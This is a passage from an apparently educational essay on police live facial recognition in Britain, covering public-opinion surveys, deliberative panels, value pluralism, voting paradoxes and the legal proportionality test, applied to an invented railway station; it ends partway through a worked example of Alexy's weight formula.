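People also changed their answers when the question became more specific. Eight per cent said that the police should never use live scanning to find suspects. When the survey then listed crimes, only 30 per cent of that group still ruled it out for every crime, and 54 per cent accepted it for murder. Perhaps they had answered the general question without thinking of murderers. But a list of crimes also draws attention to the benefits. The survey's description of live scanning mentioned that an officer reviews each match, but not how often matches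 are wrong. If people had read about Shaun Thompson's mistaken stop instead of a list of crimes, some supporters might have become less willing to accept live scanning.

People can also support police use of the technology while having concerns about it. In the Home Office survey, only 7 per cent picked none of the listed concerns and 4 per cent were unsure, so about 89 per cent had at least one. More than half of all respondents therefore both supported police use and had a concern about it. Jaffer (2026), in *'Orwellian mass surveillance'*, reports polling in which most Londoners raised concerns about the technology, which need not conflict with the support the Home Office found.

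Some of this support may rest on a mistaken belief about regulation. Only a quarter of the respondents had heard "a lot" or "a fair amount" about police use of the technology. King's College London's *Police use of facial recognition technology in the UK* found significant gaps in people's awareness of how little regulation there was. People who support the cameras because they assume a strict law governs them may not support their use under the current rules.

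### Purpose, operator and trust

In the Home Office survey, acceptance was highest for terrorism, murder and sexual violence, and lower for fraud and antisocial behaviour. Slightly more people accepted live scanning to find vulnerable people than to find suspects. The level of crime in an area mattered much more. 45 per cent said live scanning was always acceptable in high-crime areas, compared with 14 per cent for low-crime areas.

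The 70 per cent who accept live scanning at stations may have been imagining a bomber. If the watchlist at the invented station included shoplifters, the figure would be little evidence for the police chief to cite that those people accept the scheme.

Public acceptance also depends on who runs the system. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Public attitudes to facial recognition technology* (2019), a British survey, found that people's support for police use depended on limits and safeguards, and that they didn't trust private companies to use the technology ethically. So if the station's landlord asked to share the cameras, the board couldn't assume that passengers who accept police scanning would accept that too.

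People who trusted the police more were much more likely to support police use of facial recognition. Support was 81 per cent among those who trusted them completely, 46 per cent among those who did not trust them very much and 30 per cent among those who did not trust them at all. This doesn't prove that trust produces support. A man whom officers have often stopped for no good reason may both distrust them and oppose facial recognition because of that experience.

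The deliberative project, SurPRISE, also found that people who trusted security agencies were more willing to accept surveillance. A general sense of threat made no significant difference, according to CORDIS's *Final Report Summary*. This can be consistent with the British finding about areas with high crime, because SurPRISE measured how threatened people felt themselves, while the British finding concerned how dangerous they thought the place was. A person who feels safe may still accept cameras somewhere she believes is dangerous for others.

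### Inferring preferences from choices

The PACT project made people choose between options rather than letting them approve of everything at once, as surveys do. According to RAND's *Assessing the Public Perception of Security and Privacy*, it collected answers from more than 26,000 people in 27 countries about three situations: travelling by train or metro, choosing an internet provider, and buying a device or service to store health information. *Public Perception of Security and Privacy* (Patil, Patruni and colleagues, 2015) reports that each person answered five questions about each of two situations. Every question offered two options and a third choice, "none of these", and described the two options by features such as what cameras record, who can see the recordings and what the option costs.

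To infer preferences from the answers, researchers assume that each feature adds to or subtracts from an option's appeal, and that people usually pick the option with the highest total. A random element covers everything the researchers can't observe. If two options have totals *a* and *b*, the standard model gives the probability of choosing the first as

e^*a* / (e^*a* + e^*b*).

A computer then finds the weights that make the choices people actually made as likely as possible.

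Suppose passengers at the invented station choose between two entrances, leaving aside the option "none of these". One has a guard, worth +1.0, and face scanning, worth −0.6, so its total is 0.4. The other has neither, so its total is 0. The model predicts that about 60 per cent will choose the first. If each 10 pence added to the fare subtracts 0.2, avoiding the scan is worth 30 pence to the average passenger. The average would be the same whether everyone would pay 30 pence or nine passengers in ten would pay nothing and the tenth would pay £3. Researchers can look for such differences, but a board that saw only the average would overlook the passengers who object most to the scan.

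In the PACT results, most people preferred some storage of camera recordings when they travelled but disliked any storage of data about their internet use. *Public preferences for internet surveillance, data retention and privacy enhancing services* (Potoglou, Dunkerley and colleagues, 2017) analysed 16,463 responses about internet providers. If a provider did keep data, people preferred a limit of one month. They saw some benefit in continuous police surveillance, but only under a law that held the police to account. In separate questions, 68.2 per cent expressed concern about people sharing child pornography online and 62 per cent about the improper handling of personal information, so many must have worried about both.

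In *Beyond the security paradox*, Pavone, Kirstie and colleagues (2017) criticise many earlier studies for assuming the trade-off they claimed to measure, because they asked people which liberties they would give up for security but never whether the technology met a need they had. PACT is open to part of this criticism. Potoglou and colleagues base their design on the idea of a "privacy calculus", in which people weigh the risks of disclosing information against the benefits.

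A choice experiment doesn't have to assume that more security means less privacy. Researchers can describe an option that is better on both counts, and the weights can show that people like a feature the designers expected them to dislike. RAND concluded from the results that people's preferences were much more nuanced than a simple inverse relationship. The method does assume that enough of one feature can make up for a loss of another. If the commuter wouldn't accept scanning no matter what she got in return, she can only keep choosing the other entrance or "none of these", and the model treats her as someone with a very strong preference. She also can't choose better lighting unless the designers included it.

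A larger problem for the police board is that the experiment treats people as customers. Someone who chooses an internet provider chooses mainly for herself. The commuter might pick the entrance without cameras for her own journey but still vote to install cameras for the nurse's sake. A question about her own journey would record only her choice of entrance.

### What people conclude after discussion

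SurPRISE gave people more time, holding 12 day-long meetings in nine European countries between January and March 2014. About 2,000 people attended, and each country's group roughly matched the make-up of its population. Participants received a magazine in advance and watched short films in which experts disagreed. Then they talked at small tables with a facilitator and a note-taker, voted electronically and wrote recommendations. They discussed cameras that analyse footage automatically, the tracking of smartphones, and deep packet inspection, which examines the contents of internet traffic.

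Pavone and colleagues report that 59 per cent wanted such technologies in routine use to improve national security, while 67 per cent worried that they eroded privacy. Sixty-nine per cent wanted governments to give priority to approaches that didn't involve surveillance technology. At least 28 per cent must therefore have wanted both routine use of the technologies and priority for alternatives. At the station, such people might support the cameras but want the guards and lights first.

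People in the discussions also meant different things by the same words. Participants in Germany, Austria and Switzerland tended to think of privacy as being left alone, whereas those in Spain and Hungary thought more about controlling their data. Instantly deleting the record of the commuter's face would partly satisfy the second group but not the first. An ordinary survey of how much people valued "privacy" would have combined their answers without distinguishing the two meanings.

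Participants in every country wanted surveillance systems to meet several of the same conditions. Only public authorities should operate the systems, and they should do so for public benefit. The benefits had to be much greater than the drawbacks, especially compared with less intrusive measures. Participants also wanted people to be able to opt in or, where that was impossible, at least to know they were being watched. Finally, they wanted the systems to be used to look for specific targets instead of watching everyone. Live facial recognition only partly meets this last condition, since the police look for specific people by scanning everybody.

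In 2020 the Ada Lovelace Institute convened a Citizens' Biometrics Council of 50 members of the British public, who heard from experts and discussed biometric technology in workshops. They asked for more comprehensive laws, an independent oversight body with real authority, and minimum standards for the technology's design and use, but they didn't reject biometrics outright. The British government's 2026 plan for a new statute and regulator resembles the first two requests.

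Deliberation shows what people think once they know more, and brings out reasons that questionnaires miss. It can't reliably show what the whole population thinks, because most people will never spend a day discussing a technology such as deep packet inspection. The organisers also choose the experts and write the briefing. SurPRISE set out to re-examine the idea of a trade-off, and material prepared by people who doubted that idea may have encouraged participants to doubt it too. The board could reduce this risk by having the police and their critics agree on the briefing, or by letting participants call their own witnesses.

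### Does acceptance make a measure justified?

When the British government announced its plan in November 2026, the Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026) said the consultation had shown "strong support" for using the technology and a need for stronger safeguards. In the random survey the year before, 63 per cent supported its use, but only 14 per cent did so strongly, while the other 49 per cent tended to support it.

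Suppose, though, that 70 per cent of passengers at the invented station firmly accepted the cameras. The board would have good evidence that scanning troubles most passengers little, but none that the lookalike ought to put up with five alerts a month, because hardly anyone who answered expects to be in his position. They would have accepted their own small burden and also his much larger one, which wasn't theirs to accept. The survey would also give his answer the same weight as anyone else's, however often the police stop him.

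British opinion on police facial recognition is divided partly by ethnicity. In the Home Office survey, Black respondents were more likely than others to oppose police use, and people from ethnic minorities were more likely to say that they would avoid, or consider avoiding, an area with live scanning. The Record's *British officials seek to expand facial recognition tech use* reports that official tests of the police's software found it more likely to include some demographic groups wrongly in its search results. The survey recruited extra people from ethnic minorities, which makes their views easier to see. But researchers weight each group by its size when they calculate the national figure, so a large majority can outweigh a small group even if that group has the most to lose.

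Majority opposition wouldn't settle the question either. Suppose that all of the station's 2,000 regular evening passengers wanted the cameras, but 60 per cent of the 48,000 daytime passengers didn't. The cameras would lose by 28,800 votes to 21,200, mostly because of people who are at home when the robberies happen. The nurse could fairly object that they had voted away her protection at no risk to themselves. (With three or more options, majority votes may not even produce a consistent ranking.)

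The board would owe the lookalike a justification that doesn't depend on how many people approve, as well as some effort to reduce the number of stops. Democracies often let majorities impose burdens, and people who vote against a tax still have to pay it. But a tax usually falls on everyone in a broad category, under rules they can read in advance. The lookalike is stopped because software confuses his face with another man's, and he can't avoid that by changing anything he does.

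The board still isn't entitled to decide without asking anyone. Even a sensible decision lacks legitimacy if the people subject to it have no good reason to accept the decider's authority. Police scanned crowds in London as early as 2016, but the government didn't open its consultation on a new law until December 2025. Liberty, a British civil liberties group, points out that the Home Office and the police were committed to the technology by then. Liberty calls it legitimate to believe that they should never use it, but people who hold that view had little chance of prevailing. It also criticises the notice people get of a deployment, which may be only a sign near the van and a social media post that morning.

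This objection is strong because people who weren't asked may reasonably refuse to treat the outcome as theirs. But asking may not be enough. Anyone could answer the government's consultation, so those who did were mostly people who knew about it and had time to respond. The Home Office therefore planned separate discussions with under-represented groups who might not take part in a consultation. Its *Police use of facial recognition technology: a public dialogue* reports the findings, and its *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics, facial recognition* (2026) lists this work alongside the survey as part of the basis for its proposals. Such a dialogue lets groups whose views are hidden by a national percentage explain their objections, but it gives them no power over the decision.

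William Webster, Britain's biometrics commissioner, welcomed the government's plan but asked who would decide whether each use of facial recognition is acceptable (Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner's *Commissioner's statement on facial recognition consultation response* (2026)). A national survey can't show whether a use is acceptable at one particular station. The hypothetical board could put its question to a random sample of passengers in two versions, one of which gives the expected number of false stops, and compare the answers. It could also convene a panel that includes night workers, wheelchair users who can't take the side entrance, and people whom the police have stopped by mistake. The panel should meet before the board buys any cameras, so that it can still recommend guards instead.

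## Why the values yield no single consistent policy

A panel of passengers could agree on every estimate and still disagree about the cameras, because its members care about the four values to different degrees. Disagreements like this lead one city to install face recognition and the next to refuse it. Critics then call surveillance policy inconsistent, by which they may mean any of three things:

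- Officials have broken **equal treatment**. They decided two cases differently although the cases were alike in every way that matters.
- Officials have no **uniform verdict** on a technology. They allow it in one place and forbid it in another.
- Officials have no **fixed ranking** of values. They put security before privacy one day and privacy before security the next.

Only a breach of equal treatment is always a fault. If the hypothetical police board approves cameras at one station and refuses them at another with the same crime, crowds and alternatives to cameras, it treats somebody unfairly, even if it could have defended either decision alone. Conflicts between values don't stop the board from treating the stations alike, since it only has to look up its earlier decision and repeat it.

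No two stations are exactly alike, so an official who wants a different result can always point to some difference. A useful check is to ask whether he would have accepted the same difference as a reason for the opposite decision.

### Why one technology gets different verdicts

A phone that unlocks by recognising its owner's face can use much the same software as a camera that scans a crowd. A commuter can willingly use the phone and object to the camera without contradicting herself.

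The American philosopher Helen Nissenbaum explains such judgements with her theory of **contextual integrity**. On her view, people mostly want information about themselves to travel in ways that suit the setting in which they gave it, rather than to stay secret. Whether it does so depends on whom the information is about, who sends and receives it, what kind of information it is and on what terms it is passed on. A doctor who tells a specialist about a patient's drinking respects the norms of medicine, but she breaks them if she tells the patient's employer the same facts.

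*How to do it right* (Abomhara, Yildirim Yayilgan and colleagues, 2022) describes how European governments set up the fingerprint database EURODAC to apply their agreement on asylum claims. Soon afterwards, police and other law enforcement agencies gained access to the same fingerprints for a new purpose.

The setting also affects what respect for autonomy requires. Abomhara and colleagues cite a British study in which 0.62 per cent of disabled participants could not register a fingerprint, a face or an iris. An automatic border gate that opens only for registered travellers would shut these people out, so the border also needs a staffed desk. Live scanning at the invented station requires no registration, so this finding is not a reason for the board to provide a desk there.

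Ordinary people reason this way too. In *Broadening Privacy and Surveillance*, Wong, Valdez and colleagues (2023) presented 14 people with hypothetical uses of home cameras by parents, landlords and employers of domestic workers. The scenarios were meant to explore privacy and surveillance, but participants also raised autonomy, physical safety, property rights, trust and fairness. The sample is too small to show how common each concern is.

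Contextual integrity works best where a setting has clear norms, as a doctor's surgery does. A railway station is a place to catch trains, a row of shops and part of a police officer's beat, and each has its own norms about who may study a passenger's face. Norms also change. Passengers might think scanning normal after ten years of it, and it could then seem acceptable under the theory. Nissenbaum responds by asking whether a new practice serves the purposes of the setting. A station's purposes include letting the nurse travel safely and the commuter travel freely, so the board still has to choose between safety and freedom.

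Even a person who cared only about total happiness would judge the phone and the camera separately, because they have different effects. Differences in context are therefore enough to show that no single verdict on face recognition is right in every case, even if there is only one value to consider.

### Several values, or one?

**Value pluralism** is the view that there are several basic values, which can conflict and don't reduce to a single one. Its best-known modern defender, the historian of ideas Isaiah Berlin, observed in *Two Concepts of Liberty* (1969) that where people agree about ends, only technical questions about means remain. If everyone at the station wanted only fewer assaults, statisticians could choose between guards and cameras.

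Berlin also insisted that a loss remains a loss even when it is justified. The city may be right to scan the commuter for the nurse's sake, but it shouldn't tell the commuter that being scanned has given her some higher kind of freedom.

The opposite view, **monism**, is that there is only one basic value, such as happiness. *Value Pluralism versus Value Monism* (2023) counts Jeremy Bentham and John Stuart Mill among its supporters, and discusses an objection based on regret. If only one thing matters, someone who chooses the option with more of it has nothing to regret, just as nobody regrets taking £20 instead of £10. But a board that rightly installs the cameras should still regret what happens to the lookalike, which suggests that the board has lost something the gain in safety doesn't replace.

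The objection relies on regret, which is poor evidence that the options cannot be compared. A monist can regret that the loss falls on one person and the gain on another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* also points out that someone may miss the chocolate ice cream she gave up even though she clearly prefers vanilla.

Pluralism doesn't by itself rule out a fixed ranking either, since a city could believe in all four values and always put security first. Philosophers say that one value **trumps** another if even the smallest amount of it is worth more than any amount of the other. If security trumped privacy, a city would have to put cameras in the station toilets to prevent one assault in a century. The police could not search for a kidnapped child if privacy trumped security and the search exposed one stranger's face. Hardly anyone would accept either ranking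 once they saw what it implied.

A more sensible policy would set how many false alerts to accept for each robbery prevented, say 100. That requires a common scale for comparing them, which many pluralists think doesn't exist.

### Neither better, nor worse, nor equal

Two values are **incommensurable** if people can't measure them on one common scale. Philosophers often apply the word to options as well, when neither is better and they aren't equally good. The philosopher Joseph Raz gave the example of choosing between successful careers as a lawyer and as a clarinettist. Neither career seems better. If they were exactly equal, a slightly better legal career would be better than the musical one, but it doesn't seem to be.

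The American philosopher Ruth Chang calls this the small-improvement argument. To apply it to the station, suppose the board knows for certain that over six months the cameras would prevent 12 robberies and cause 900 false alerts, or five a day. After long discussion, the board can't say that having the cameras is better or worse than not having them. The supplier then offers a version that would prevent as many robberies but cause 890 false alerts.

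1. The original cameras are neither better nor worse than no cameras.
2. The improved cameras are better than the original ones.
3. The improved cameras are still not better than no cameras.
4. If the original cameras and no cameras were equally good, the improved cameras would have to be better than no cameras. That contradicts step 3.

So the original cameras are neither better nor worse than no cameras, and the two options aren't equally good either. If they were, a slight improvement to one would make it the better option, but people who are torn about surveillance don't change their minds over a difference of ten alerts in 900.

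One reply is that there is a correct answer, but the board's members haven't found it. This is often true of real boards, which don't know how many robberies cameras prevent. The reply is less convincing here because the board knows all the effects, though its members might still lack moral insight.

Others, including James Griffin and John Broome, attribute this to vagueness. Some men are borderline cases of baldness, and counting their hairs won't settle whether they are bald. In the same way, it may be neither true nor false that the cameras are better.

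Chang (2002), in *The possibility of parity*, proposes a fourth relation besides better, worse and equal, which she calls being "on a par". Mozart was neither more nor less creative than Michelangelo, and they worked in such different arts that calling them exactly equal seems wrong. But Chang thinks people can still compare them. Mozart was clearly more creative than a hopeless sculptor. In a series of sculptors that runs from the hopeless one to Michelangelo, each slightly better than the last, she argues that no small step could suddenly make a comparison with Mozart impossible. Critics suspect a trick like the one in the ancient puzzle of the heap, where removing one grain never seems to stop it from being a heap.

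Whether the problem is vagueness or parity hardly matters to the board, since no further calculation would settle the question in either case. Whether it is ignorance matters more, because the board would then have a reason to keep studying.

Raz also thinks that some relationships depend on refusing to name a price. Someone offered money to leave a spouse for a month will probably feel insulted. Raz concludes that people who would haggle over companionship can't fully have it, not that it is worth more than money. If the commuter refuses to be scanned at any price, she may likewise not regard her anonymity as for sale. But the board has a budget and can't always refuse to compare such things with money.

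### Choosing without a winner

If a choice is justified only when the chosen option is at least as good as every other, the board can justify neither installing the cameras nor refusing them. The economist Amartya Sen defends a weaker condition, that no other option is better, which would allow the board to do either.

That freedom is dangerous because the board could install the improved cameras, remove them a year later and then buy an inferior system that causes 950 false alerts. At each step, the new arrangement might be neither better nor worse than the one it replaced, but the board would have paid for two systems and ended up with the worse one.

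According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Broome answers that anyone who rejects the good option has also rejected worse versions of it. So the board can't buy the 950-alert system without going back on its decision to remove the better one. It may change its mind, but it should say so and give a reason. Incommensurability makes a record of past decisions more useful, because the values alone won't keep the board's decisions consistent.

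### Consistent members, inconsistent board

So far, the board has acted like a single person. Now suppose it has three members, Anna, Ben and Carol, who agree that the board should install the cameras only if the cameras are necessary and the intrusion is acceptable. Ben thinks the cameras are necessary but too intrusive. Carol doesn't mind the intrusion but thinks the cameras are unnecessary because guards would be enough.

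| | The cameras are necessary | The intrusion is acceptable | Install the cameras |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ben | Yes | No | No |
| Carol | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each member's answers are consistent, but if the board votes on all three questions, it will declare the cameras necessary and acceptable and then reject them.

List and Pettit (2002), in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, call this the **discursive dilemma**. Legal scholars first noticed it in courts with several judges, who may have to decide both whether a valid contract existed and whether the defendant broke it. The board installs the cameras if it votes on the two premises and accepts what follows, but not if it votes only on whether to install them. A chair who knows the members' opinions can get either result by choosing the procedure.

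With more premises, voting on each one separately can produce a decision that no voter wants. In another of List and Pettit's examples, three workers consider giving up a pay rise to buy a safety device. Most think the danger is serious, most think the device is effective and most think the loss of pay is bearable, but each worker rejects at least one of these claims and so opposes the purchase. If they vote on the premises, they still buy the device.

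A cleverer voting rule won't remove the problem. List and Pettit proved that no rule can satisfy three conditions and always produce a complete and consistent set of group judgements. The rule must accept any combination of consistent individual views, give every member equal weight and handle every question in the same way. A group has to give something up:

- It can encourage discussion until opinions line up. If Carol came to agree with Ben that the intrusion was too great, the majority would find the cameras necessary but unacceptable, and would consistently reject them. Nobody can guarantee that discussion will have this effect.
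- It can let one person settle contradictions, at the expense of equality among the members.
- It can give the premises priority. The board then has coherent reasons to publish, but may install a system that most of its members oppose.
- It can demand larger majorities. With three linked questions, requiring more than two-thirds support for any answer prevents contradictions. That means all three votes on this board, or seven on a board of nine, and many questions would go unanswered.

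For a measure that burdens people who have done nothing wrong, a vote on the measure itself seems better, because the police then get the power only if a majority accepts the whole case for it. However, the board may have no single explanation for a refusal, and would have to publish each member's reasons and admit that they differ. Any procedure that splits a decision into stages, as the proportionality test does, can face the same difficulty.

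### A vote that goes round in circles

A group can also contradict itself when it votes only on policies and not on the premises behind them. Suppose a parliament has three parties of equal size and three options for police face recognition: a ban, use only with a judge's warrant, or general use.

| Party | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy Party | Ban | Warrant only | General use |
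| Centre Party | Warrant only | General use | Ban |
| Thrift Party | General use | Ban | Warrant only |

The Thrift Party ranks warrant-only use last because the country would pay for all the cameras and catch hardly anybody. The Privacy and Thrift parties prefer a ban to warrant-only use. The Privacy and Centre parties prefer warrant-only use to general use, and the Centre and Thrift parties prefer general use to a ban. Each pair of parties is a majority, so the majority's preferences form a cycle.

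The result therefore depends on the order of voting. If members first choose between a ban and warrants, the ban wins and then loses to general use. If they first choose between a ban and general use, general use wins and then loses to warrants. A speaker who wanted the ban could get it by having members first choose between warrants and general use.

The French philosopher Nicolas de Condorcet described such cycles in 1785. In the twentieth century the economist Kenneth Arrow proved a more general result, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* explains. With three or more options, no voting method can turn every possible set of individual rankings into a consistent group ranking while meeting modest conditions, including following unanimous preferences, letting no single person dictate the result, and ranking any two options only by how people rank those two.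 A similar cycle can arise for one person if she compares options by counting how many of her values favour each.

However, cycles occur only with certain patterns of opinion. Suppose an odd number of voters all see the options as running from strict to permissive, and each likes an option less the further it is from their favourite. The middle voter's favourite then beats every alternative. The cycle in the invented parliament would not occur without the Thrift Party, which prefers both extremes to the compromise. Many people see surveillance in terms of more or less, so cycles may be uncommon. But a parliament should check for one before treating the winner of the final vote as the will of the majority.

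### The case for a single principle

Utilitarians think the right policy is the one that produces the most total welfare. They value both privacy and security for their effects on welfare, so they need no separate ranking of the two. Posner and Vermeule's ideal government makes a similar calculation. On the invented figures, the cameras cause 75 false alerts for each robbery they prevent. Utilitarians would therefore say the board should install the cameras if a robbery does more harm than 75 false alerts and the board has counted all the other harms and expenses.

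This approach has two advantages. It makes officials say how many false alerts they would accept, which their decisions already imply, and it exposes waste. Suppose a city approves cameras at one station that cause 200 false alerts per robbery prevented, and refuses them at another where they would cause 20. If the cameras would prevent equally many robberies at either station, swapping the two decisions would give the same safety with a tenth of the false alerts. Pluralists should accept this argument too, since the swap doesn't reduce security and needs no exchange rate.

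Utilitarians can also answer Arrow, whose theorem applies when a group decides using only people's rankings. Sen showed that the group can avoid the problem if it also knows how much each person gains or loses, on a scale that allows comparisons between people. Arrow thought such comparisons had no meaning. Rough ones seem possible, since a rape plainly does more harm than a brief stop, but nobody knows how to compare harms precisely enough to choose between 75 false alerts and one robbery.

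A further objection is that if enough passengers each gain a little, their gains can outweigh almost any burden on the lookalike. Utilitarians reply that five stops a month would make him miserable and that the sum includes his misery. This protects him only if his misery outweighs the passengers' combined gains.

The philosopher John Rawls offered a ranking that avoids this. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), he argued that a state may limit basic liberties only for the sake of basic liberties, and never to make people richer. If scanning passengers' faces limited a basic liberty, a landlord couldn't justify it by the profits from selling more coffee. But Rawls's list of basic liberties includes the freedom of the person, which he later said covers freedom from assault. The nurse can therefore appeal to the same list, and Rawls accepted that basic liberties may limit one another. His rule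 excludes some bad reasons for surveillance but doesn't settle the dispute between the nurse and the commuter.

The American legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin argued in *Justice for Hedgehogs* (2011) that values don't conflict when properly understood, and that people should interpret each value in light of the others. On his view, for example, liberty doesn't include a freedom to kill, so a law against murder takes no liberty from anyone. Similarly, if the commuter has no right to stay unidentified when identification is needed to prevent rape, the cameras take nothing she was entitled to.

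Dworkin is right that crude definitions create false conflicts. Nobody could ride a train if privacy meant never being seen. But to decide what the commuter is entitled to, the board would still have to consider the nurse's danger and the commuter's reasons for refusing. It would be answering the same hard question when it defined privacy, and the public may find that harder to see.

Campaigners for a complete ban on live facial recognition don't need to claim that privacy always outweighs security. They can argue that officials who decide case by case will approve too many schemes, because the police want the power and supply most of the evidence, and because camera networks are cheap to extend once they are in place. If boards would approve ten schemes, three of which would do more good than harm, a ban would block those three but also the seven that would not.

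Many people support an absolute rule against torture for similar reasons, although philosophers can imagine exceptions. The comparison is imperfect because torture wrongs its victim every time, whereas most people who pass a camera suffer little. The case for a ban depends on how often boards would be wrong and how much harm their mistakes would do, and there is little evidence on either. A ban on scanning crowds is easier to defend on these grounds than a ban on all face recognition, which would also cover face unlock on the commuter's phone.

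### Ways of coping

The Dutch philosopher Ibo van de Poel describes four responses to a conflict of values in slides published by KNVI, a Dutch association of information professionals. People can calculate the best option, accept one that is good enough, rethink what the values require, or look for a new option.

His example calculation compares three designs for an AI system. A system that explains its decisions more fully may reveal more about people, so the designs score differently on privacy and explainability. In the slides, he multiplies the privacy scores by three and the explainability scores by two. The last column shows the results with weights of five and four instead.

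| Design | Privacy | Explainability | Total, weights 3 and 2 | Total, weights 5 and 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 1 | 17 | 29 |
| B | 3 | 3 | 15 | 27 |
| C | 2 | 5 | 16 | 30 |

Design A scores highest with the original weights and design C with the new ones, although few people could say why one pair is more accurate. According to the slides, such a calculation isn't necessarily more objective than other methods. Design B can't score highest with any weights, but it is the only design left if the buyers require at least three points for each value.

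Setting minimum standards suits public bodies because they can publish the standards in advance. For the station, the board might require that no passenger be stopped by mistake more than twice a year and that the police find at least a certain number of violent offenders. Somebody still has to choose the minimums, and several options or none may meet them.

Thinking again means turning a vague value into a norm that people can check. "Respect privacy" might become "keep no record of anyone who isn't on the watchlist". The police can then show whether they comply, and the board may find that the norm is compatible with the cameras. Officials may keep rewriting the norm until it permits what they already wanted, so the board should ask the commuter whether the new wording still covers what she cared about.

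New options can reduce a conflict between values. *Values in Design and Responsible Innovation* (Taebi, 2021) discusses airport body scanners, whose designers had to consider security, privacy and safety. Early machines showed staff a revealing image of each passenger's body. Later software showed a generic figure with marks where an officer should search. Passengers gained privacy and airports kept their scanners, though people still had to submit to a scan.

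*Ethics in the COVID-19 pandemic* makes the related point that some dilemmas exist only because of earlier bad decisions, such as cuts to healthcare budgets. If the city removed the station's night guards five years ago to save money, it helped create the choice between the nurse's safety and the commuter's privacy. The city would have a special duty to consider paying for guards again.

These methods still leave cases where reasonable boards would disagree, but a city can require all of them to follow a consistent procedure. Each board would answer the same questions, use the same standards of evidence, hear from the people who bear the burden and publish its reasons. It would follow its earlier decisions unless it could point to a relevant difference or admitted that it had changed its mind. Two boards could then reach opposite decisions about similar stations without either having been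 careless. But a single board deciding for both stations would still have to treat them equally.

### Does pluralism excuse arbitrary decisions?

A sceptic will say that if the values have no common measure, a board can approve whatever the police chief wants, say the choice was difficult and never be wrong. A procedure may not prevent this. For instance, the framework that Abomhara and colleagues propose for border police helps officers think through the values at stake but doesn't provide specific answers, so two officers could follow it conscientiously and treat the same traveller differently.

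Incommensurability justifies fewer choices than the sceptic fears, because it applies only where no option is better, and many options are plainly worse than others. If guards would prevent as many robberies as cameras at the same cost and without scanning anyone, the board can't defend the cameras by saying that privacy and security are hard to compare. It also can't claim that no option is better before it has estimated what each would do.

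Some discretion remains among the options that pass these checks, as it would for a monist who couldn't measure welfare precisely. The board should admit this instead of pretending that the evidence left it no choice. It can also commit to applying its reasons consistently. If it refuses the cameras because 75 false alerts are too many for one robbery, it must apply the same standard at the next station, even if its members know the victims there.

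## Weighing the values with the proportionality test

Boards that give privacy and security different weights can still ask the same questions in the same order. The **proportionality test** is a standard list of such questions that courts use to decide whether a public body may interfere with somebody's rights. It grew out of nineteenth-century Prussian rulings on police powers, and courts in countries such as Canada and South Africa now use some version of it.

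The full test has five stages. A measure needs a clear legal basis and a legitimate aim. It must help to achieve that aim, which lawyers call suitability. It must also be necessary, meaning that no milder measure would do instead. Finally, its benefits must justify the harm to the right, which is called balance, or proportionality in the strict sense. A measure has to pass every stage, so one with no legal basis fails even if the balance is favourable.

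### What each stage requires

British police need no special statute to scan faces. *R (Thompson and Carlo) v Commissioner of Police for the Metropolis* (Holgate and Farbey, 2026), a High Court judgment on London's cameras, traces the power to the police's common-law duty to prevent and detect crime. Taking fingerprints or DNA does require a statute, because it is physically intrusive. But under the European Convention on Human Rights, people must be able to find and understand the rules, and the rules must stop officials from acting on "whim, caprice, malice or predilection".

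Britain's Terrorism Act 2000 let officers stop and search people on a hunch, and in 2010 the European Court of Human Rights found that power too arbitrary to be lawful. In 2015 the UK Supreme Court upheld a power to search for knives. To use that power, the police needed evidence that searches were necessary, had to confine them to a defined area for a limited time, and had to record their reasons.

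To judge the legal basis, a board needs the written rules and should test them on difficult cases, such as whether an officer may put a witness on the watchlist. People often mistake a clear rule for a justified one. A law requiring the police to scan every face in the country at all times would be clear enough to pass this stage and would have to fail at a later one.

Almost every surveillance measure has a legitimate aim, so the mistakes at this step are in how the aim is worded. Nearly anything contributes to an aim as broad as "public safety", but an aim can also be so narrow that only one tool could achieve it. The Metropolitan Police's policy allows officers at a crime hotspot to use the cameras only to locate people on the watchlist. This is a sensible limit, but an officer who mistook it for the aim would never consider guards or street lights, since they don't locate anybody. The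 board needs an aim that describes the harm, and records of when, where and to whom it happens.

Suitability is easy to satisfy, because a measure only has to contribute something to its aim. Officials often show only that the equipment works, or that the place has a lot of crime, rather than comparing similar places with and without the measure. The London policy allows the second mistake. The authorising officer must be satisfied that a deployment is likely to achieve its objective, but the supporting evidence is crime data, intelligence or experience showing that the deployment falls within a permitted use. Such evidence can show that robbers visit a street, but not that cameras would catch them. In the railway trial that Carter describes, police scanned half a million faces and made no arrests, though they had presumably expected to find someone at those stations.

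The necessity test has a strict and a looser version. Under the strict version, a measure fails only if a milder alternative would work at least as well. Under the looser version, which comes from *Bank Mellat v HM Treasury* (2013), a UK Supreme Court case about sanctions on an Iranian bank, a measure fails if a milder alternative could be used without "unacceptably compromising" the aim. A board needs a list of realistic alternatives, with an estimate of what each would cost and achieve, because comparing the measure only with doing nothing does not test necessity.

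At the last stage, judges weigh the severity of the interference against the importance of the aim, but only, in the words of *Bank Mellat*, "to the extent that the measure will contribute to its achievement". So the board should weigh only the robberies that cameras would prevent. Even experienced judges disagree at this stage. In June 2026 five Court of Appeal judges overturned a ruling against the government's ban on Palestine Action, a protest group. As Metzer (2026) explains in *Court of Appeal upholds Palestine Action proscription*, they held that the lower court's errors included its assessment of whether the ban struck a fair balance with freedom of expression and assembly.

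### Alexy's weight formula

The German legal philosopher Robert Alexy, best known for *A Theory of Constitutional Rights* (1985), tried to make the last stage more orderly. He gives each side three ratings and multiplies them:

weight = intensity of interference × abstract weight × reliability of the evidence

Intensity means how badly the measure would harm privacy or, for security, how badly people's safety would suffer without it. Abstract weight is the importance of each value apart from the case. Alexy rates both intensity and abstract weight as 1 (light), 2 (moderate) or 4 (serious). He rates the evidence as 1 if it is reliable, 1/2 if it is plausible and 1/4 if it is merely not evidently false.

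Suppose a city wants to scan faces to prevent serious violence. The interference with privacy is moderate and certain to happen. The threat to security is serious, but there is hardly any evidence that scanning would reduce it. Both values have a moderate abstract weight.

| Evidence that the measure improves security | Privacy | Security | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not evidently false (1/4) | 2 × 2 × 1 = 4 | 4 × 2 × 1/4 = 2 | Privacy prevails |
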